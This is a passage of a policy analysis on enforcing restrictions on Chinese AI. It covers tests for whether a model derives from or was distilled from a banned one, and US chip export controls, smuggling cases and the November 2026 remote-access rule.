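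Two later evaluations of the same test got very different results. *Witness Overlap* (2026) ran it on 176 models and found that it caught 146 of 160 derived pairs, with one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) found that it caught only 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The older test probably did poorly because the models being compared received prompts in different formats. Many of the *Stemma* experiments paired a base model, which continues raw text, with a chatbot, whose software wraps every prompt in hidden formatting. When both models received raw text, the older test did well again. A regulator testing a finished product through its API usually cannot remove the formatting, so its results may be closer to the poor ones.

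As a replacement, Zhang and colleagues propose Stemma, which tests for inherited mistakes. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions to which the parent reliably gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually does not. It then puts each question to the suspect model four times, with the options in a different order each time. A model that repeats the parent's mistakes is probably related to it. Stemma caught 87.8% of related pairs at the same 1% false-alarm rate, and each check took under a minute.

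Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide a model's origin. Stemma uses questions from a public exam, so a dishonest developer could train a model to answer that exam differently. Keeping the questions secret would make this harder.

Stronger proof is possible if the original developer cooperates. Models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a suspected derivative has better memorized the text that the original model was trained on later. Because developers shuffle training data, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, and the tester can calculate the exact probability of that. The method gave overwhelming evidence for all but six of more than 40 derivatives. But the tester needs the original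 model's training records, which Moonshot or DeepSeek would have little reason to give to a state that was banning their models.

### Heavy retraining and distillation

All these tests become less sensitive the more a developer changes the model. Nikolić and colleagues found that about 10% of derivatives were closer to some other model than to their true parent. They assumed that few developers would retrain a model heavily enough to hide its origin, because this would cost nearly as much as starting again. Composer 2.5, which none of these evaluations included, shows that a well-funded company may retrain that heavily for ordinary commercial reasons. The largest models in the *Stemma* experiments had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, so the published error rates may not apply at that size.

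Distillation is a different problem because the new model never contains the teacher's weights. Zhang and colleagues class a distilled model with the weights it started from. One of their examples is a model from the French company Mistral that somebody trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. If Stemma works perfectly, it identifies that model as Mistral's and finds no link to DeepSeek.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for a model's teacher by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. The method measures how predictable text from each possible teacher is to each version. If predictability has increased much more for DeepSeek's text than for any other teacher's, the developer probably trained the newer version on DeepSeek's answers. The method picked the right teacher out of ten for all seven publicly released models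 in the main comparison.

The method needs an earlier version of the model and the probabilities that both versions assign to each word, which many APIs do not reveal. It also depends on the teacher's reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer. When the researchers used only DeepSeek R1's final answers, the method never identified R1 as the teacher. A regulator could get R1's reasoning easily, because anyone can run the model. American companies often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the method is better suited to finding DeepSeek's influence in an American product than to proving that DeepSeek copied an American model.

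It is harder to tell whether a developer distilled from any of the candidates at all. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold using models they had distilled themselves, and it was right in 85.5% of those cases. On publicly released models it was right in only 53.6%, little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 92.9% when they reset the threshold using other models distilled from R1. A regulator would therefore need models known to be distilled from each teacher it wanted to detect.

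A developer can make its model easier to detect by hiding a watermark, a statistical pattern, in the model's text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the watermark passed to models distilled from the watermarked one. A test for the watermark detected it in about 80% of those models' texts and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of texts from similar models without it. But the original developer has to add the watermark beforehand, and a company in an uncertified country would gain nothing by helping foreign regulators find its customers.

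### From a test result to a penalty

Imagine that a regulator tests 1,000 AI products, of which 300 contain a model derived from a banned one. These numbers are invented. If the test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of other products, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 products with a banned ancestor | 255 | 45 |
| 700 products without one | 35 | 665 |

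About 88% of the 290 flagged products break the ban. But if only 20 of the 1,000 products had a banned ancestor, the same test would flag 17 of them and 49 others, so about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. The test is therefore much more useful for checking products that already look suspicious than for screening everything on the market.

To enforce a ban on a whole country's AI, a regulator would also have to test each product against many possible parent models. If it tested against 20 Chinese models, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag up to 18% of the products built on none of them. Nikolić and colleagues avoid much of this problem by finding the closest candidate first and then running a single set of comparisons.

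Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for enforcement. A regulator could instead use a positive result as a reason to demand the developer's training records, and punish the company if the records showed it had lied. A small seller that bought its model from somebody else may not have any training records.

### Would a partial ban be enough?

A partial ban could be effective without stopping every download. A few hundred hosts and large companies probably account for most commercial use, and they are also the most likely to obey. Many smaller companies would follow because their customers or insurers asked them to. Hobbyists who kept Chinese models on their home computers would have little effect on the market.

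Like the procurement ban, though, a partial ban would put little pressure on Chinese developers. When an American company pays an American host to run Kimi, Moonshot may earn only a licence fee or nothing, so the host and its customer could lose more from a ban than Moonshot would. A ban on paying Chinese developers directly would hurt them more, and a state can impose one without restricting the weights.

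Gomes argues that restrictions would also make AI less safe by pushing people to use it where no one can see. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run smaller models on ordinary computers, where no hosting company can notice misuse. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. But those employees were breaking a workplace rule, often by opening a chatbot in a browser. A company that built a product on banned weights would risk much more, so the share of companies that would do it is probably lower than 69%.

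The safety argument is stronger for people who intend harm, but a procurement rule or hosting ban would not deter them. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found that a few dozen training examples can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes. If American hosts stopped offering Chinese models, they would also lose the chance to spot suspicious requests from less careful users. A Chinese analyst quoted by Zhang in the state-run Global Times similarly argues, about the DeepSeek order, that Washington can keep the models out of federal agencies but cannot contain their wider use. This is true at least of weights that people have already downloaded.

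Gomes expects less activity to go underground if users have a supervised alternative, such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access. An importing state could let approved hosts keep serving a banned model for a year, provided they recorded who used it and reported signs of misuse. This would give companies like Lindy time to switch to another model, but China would face even less pressure during that year.

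## American chip exports: country tiers, smuggling and rented computing power

A state that withholds chips acts before a model exists, so it does not have to search its own companies for banned Chinese models or restrict what software its residents use. Very few states can do this. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest features. The United States claims authority over much of this supply chain by treating chips made abroad with American technology as American exports. Its threat to withhold them would be weaker if another country could make comparable chips in quantity and was willing to sell them.

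The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it tried to limit how many most other countries could buy, but it dropped the plan before companies had to comply. Smugglers have kept sending chips to China, and Chinese companies have legally rented others in South-East Asia. The Commerce Department did not restrict these rentals until November 2026.

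### Eighteen allies and everyone else

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. It is the closest precedent for the export side of the certification proposal, because the number of chips a country could buy would have depended on its standing with the American government. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, describes three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, kept almost unrestricted access. China, Russia and other adversaries remained almost completely cut off. Most of the world could buy chips only up to a national cap.

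The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), each middle-tier country could have 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models at the time, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

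1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Most accounts therefore gave the cap as 50,000 chips, but that figure applied only to the H100. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so a country buying B200s would have reached its cap at about 22,000 chips.

The bureau would normally have approved licences below the cap and refused them above it. A country could double its cap by giving the American government security assurances. A single buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

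Companies could have earned better terms than their countries. A company from a middle-tier country that became a "validated end user" could have bought up to about 320,000 advanced chips through 2027 without their counting towards the national cap, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). To qualify, it would have had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding American government standard for cloud security, and accept checks on its owners, staff and suppliers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Careful companies could therefore have escaped some of the limits on their country, which careful fishermen could not do under the original shrimp ban.

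American cloud companies could get a similar authorisation covering most of the world, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

The bureau sorted countries by alliance and the risk that chips would be diverted. It did not assess their AI regulators, and it published no checklist, like the FAA's, that a middle-tier country could follow to join the eighteen. The rule is therefore a precedent for rationing chips by country, but not for rewarding good AI regulation.

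An earlier case is better evidence that withheld chips can change behaviour. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for chip sales to the United Arab Emirates. After months of negotiation, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. G42 could do all this itself, and it badly wanted the chips. Asking a government to create and fund an AI regulator would be a much larger request.

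### Why the rule failed

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, and Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that a country that could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones, and American companies would then lose it as a customer. Biden officials replied that China could not meet its own demand, let alone export in quantity. Winter-Levy noted that Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data centre abroad with its advanced AI chips.

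In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. The incident fits the officials' view, but Malaysia may have been responding to American pressure rather than a shortage of chips.

The tiers also offended friendly governments. The middle tier included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and Portugal, and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, even though the EU is a single market. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that the rule would weaken the US lead in AI, which it was meant to protect.

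The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected to the paperwork and to "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. The bureau then planned a replacement for "trusted" partners, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. Meanwhile, the administration made separate deals. In November 2025, for example, it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

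The bureau never enforced the caps, so nobody knows whether governments would have changed their policies to get higher ones. Ratings from an international body might cause less resentment than a list drawn up in Washington. But the American government would still issue the licences, and it would have to refuse sales to friendly countries that the body rated poorly.

### From the licence to the data centre

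Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell the finished machines to cloud companies, data centres and distributors. The exporter checks the buyer against government lists, asks who will use the machines and where, and applies for a licence if exports to that destination need one. American officials can visit the site afterwards, but in early 2025 the bureau had only one export control officer for all of South-East Asia.

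Until November 2026, exporters generally did not need a licence to sell to an ordinary company in Malaysia or Singapore. They did need one if they knew, or had reason to know, that the chips would go on to China or serve a forbidden purpose, so a smuggler needed a buyer who looked legitimate on paper. The bureau's May 2025 guidance, which Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) summarises, also relied on the seller's knowledge.

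The buyer may be a company that does little or no real business. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The defendants allegedly bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never sold any property. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million.

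Smugglers can also disguise chips. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, people in the same network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan", and described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

The largest case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion that a South-East Asian company bought from Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men with diverting many of the servers to China, including $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. The men allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers for inspectors to count. If the unconfirmed report about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips is right, inspections failed in that case too.

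A shell buyer can also have chips made to order. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC had made it for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced stricter checks on chip factories' customers. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and in November 2026 the bureau reduced the number of ways they can do so.

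### How many chips smugglers send to China

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from public evidence, much of it press reports of individual deals, and had to judge how much smuggling went unreported.

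The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in about three months of 2025. It found sellers asking up to $489,000 for a server with eight B200s. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year at the same rate. That is less than half of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, but the newspaper counted only the chips it could find.

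Either number looks small beside the roughly one million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, that analysts expected it to sell in China in 2024. But an H20 has only 2,368 TPP. If the 140,000 smuggled chips were all as powerful as an H100, the two groups would compare as follows:

140,000 × 15,800 ≈ 2.2 billion TPP (smuggled)

1,000,000 × 2,368 ≈ 2.4 billion TPP (legal)

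Smuggling might therefore have roughly doubled the processing power that China got from Nvidia that year, or added less than a tenth if the true number was near the bottom of the range. Smuggling at the median rate would weaken the controls considerably, though Chinese developers would still pay more than American ones and get less processing power.

### Megaspeed and the rented chip

Chinese companies can use American chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights.

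Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, and American officials suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found the chips where they were supposed to be. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, according to an Associated Press story on KSL, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

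Nvidia's visits, if thorough, would help to answer the smuggling allegation, but they would not show who was using the chips. An inspector could count every server in a Malaysian data centre, find none missing and still not know whether a Chinese company was training a model on them.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department acted against the renting of computing power on November 16, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later, before the public could comment. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns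 their customers, directly or indirectly, and the bureau will decide applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same processing performance but slower connections between chips. Those chips total about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold.

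A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of three data centres. To prevent this, the bureau counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, as they must be to train a single model efficiently. Splitting the work is much easier once a model is trained, because separate data centres can handle different users' questions.

The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social network. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models, so somebody would have to check what a company uses them for.

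Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies' own data centres in those countries, such as Microsoft's in Malaysia, are exempt if the exporter files reports, but local cloud companies have to wait for a licence.

The bureau also warns that it will look for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status under American export rules. This is quite close to what Trager and colleagues propose, since a whole country could lose trade if its government enforces a rule badly. But the bureau has not published the standard a government would have to meet.

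Malaysia's experience will not encourage other governments to tighten their export rules. In July 2025, while the United States was considering new restrictions, Malaysia began requiring exporters of American AI chips to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice. Sixteen months later, it was on the list of five anyway. Malaysia may have enforced the permits badly, or American officials may have wanted more. A government needs to know before it tightens its rules what it will get in return.

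A data centre that was already providing a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions". The United States can't easily take back chips already in Malaysia, but an operator that expects to need Nvidia's next chip has a strong reason to comply. Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable.

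The bureau regulates the shipment or transfer of a chip and makes permission depend on who will use it. It has not declared that remote access is itself an export, so its rules probably don't cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

### Chips in the trade talks

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule and said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Ten months earlier, however, the administration had made it easier to sell China powerful chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption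 of denial with case-by-case review, in which the seller must show, among other things, that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers. President Trump had announced the change in December 2025 and said the government would take 25% of the proceeds.

An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100 and more memory. A company in Shenzhen can now apply to buy H200s, while a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence before it can rent that company more than about 760 of them. Both applications get case-by-case review, so the rules don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to tell from them what the United States is trying to prevent.

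The administration has also held back controls that officials had prepared. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least 50% owned by them. It suspended this rule for a year in November, when China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2025 a committee of several agencies also approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing.

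The Commerce Department also had help writing the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, at whose direction the bureau issued the rule. The Treasury secretary had led the trade talks with China in 2025.

Bargaining like this would undermine a certification scheme, though it may be good trade policy. The prospect of getting chips would give China a reason to improve its AI regulation only if it could not get them any other way. So far it has had more success by restricting rare earth exports. Other members, such as the Netherlands or Japan, would also resent an American exception if they had asked their own companies to give up sales to China.

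### Finding the chip and the customer

Officials and researchers have proposed several ways to check where chips are and who uses them. They differ a lot in readiness.

| Remedy | What it could reveal | How someone could avoid it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Whether a chip is near enough to a trusted server | Disconnect the chip, or use it remotely | Nvidia has optional software, and a bill would make checks compulsory |
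| Customer identification | Who is renting the chips | Use a shell company, or split the order among providers | Near-term in Ansari's rating; partly required since November 2026 |
| Billing and power records | How many chips a customer uses, and often whether it is training a model | Use a private data centre, or disguise the work | Available now from cooperative providers |
| Meter inside the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Tamper with the hardware | Needs years of research and development |

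A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other chip can reply for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

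A slow or missing response doesn't prove that a chip has moved, since networks are often slow and some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. Officials would therefore use the checks mostly to decide which sites to visit. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install, initially for its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of export and require companies to report chips that turn up in the wrong place.

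American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers, Reuters reported in August 2025. These devices can help build a criminal case, but there are far too many servers to track them all this way.

Compulsory tracking could put off honest customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", citing American proposals for location checks. Nvidia denied that they did. The Chinese government had its own reasons to discourage purchases, but an Indian or Brazilian buyer might reasonably worry that an American company able to track a chip could one day control it.

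Location checks would do nothing about rented chips, which stay where they are supposed to be. Cloud companies instead have to verify who is renting them, as banks verify their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates customer identification as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. The main weakness is coordination between cloud companies, because a customer refused by one can spread its work over several others. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training powerful models, but it did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. The November rule now requires overseas data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

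Cloud companies could combine these checks with the data they already record for billing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to disguise their work.

Readings from meters inside chips would be harder to fake, and might eventually let an international inspector verify how much computing a country had used for training. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Until then, officials would have to rely on cloud companies' records for any data centre they could not inspect.

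### Does withholding chips help China make its own?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The argument against the controls is that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which uses the money to design better chips. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but sales figures partly support this argument. The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, or about 1.65 million chips, of which Huawei shipped about 812,000.

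The controls did not cause all of this, because China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them, and in January 2026 customs officers at first turned H200s away. The Chinese government would therefore probably have supported Huawei even without the controls.

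More demand helps Huawei only if it can make more chips. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. IDC's count is four times as high. Some of the difference may come from stock that TSMC made for Sophgo, and the two figures may not cover the same chips, but American officials may also have underestimated Huawei.

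Chip counts overstate Huawei's output, though, because its chips are weaker. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips for that year had about 5% of the combined processing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. If he is right, China will not be able to supply its own developers fully for some years and will have few good chips for anyone else.

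The bigger long-term risk for the United States may be that Chinese developers stop using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Most AI developers write for CUDA, and moving to another chip means rewriting and testing a lot of code. DeepSeek has now done this work for Huawei's chips, at least to run V4. Once Chinese developers have switched, they may not go back even if Nvidia's chips become available again, so a promise to restore supply would be worth less to them.

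Withholding chips gives Huawei customers, but it can serve fewer of them if it is also denied chipmaking machines. A certification scheme would need both restrictions, and therefore the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the machines, as well as the United States. It would also have to work quickly, because China could spend the time improving its chips instead of complying. Even Mexico was slow to recover its aviation rating, though it wanted the rating back and had American help, and China would have to build a new kind of regulator under pressure from a rival.
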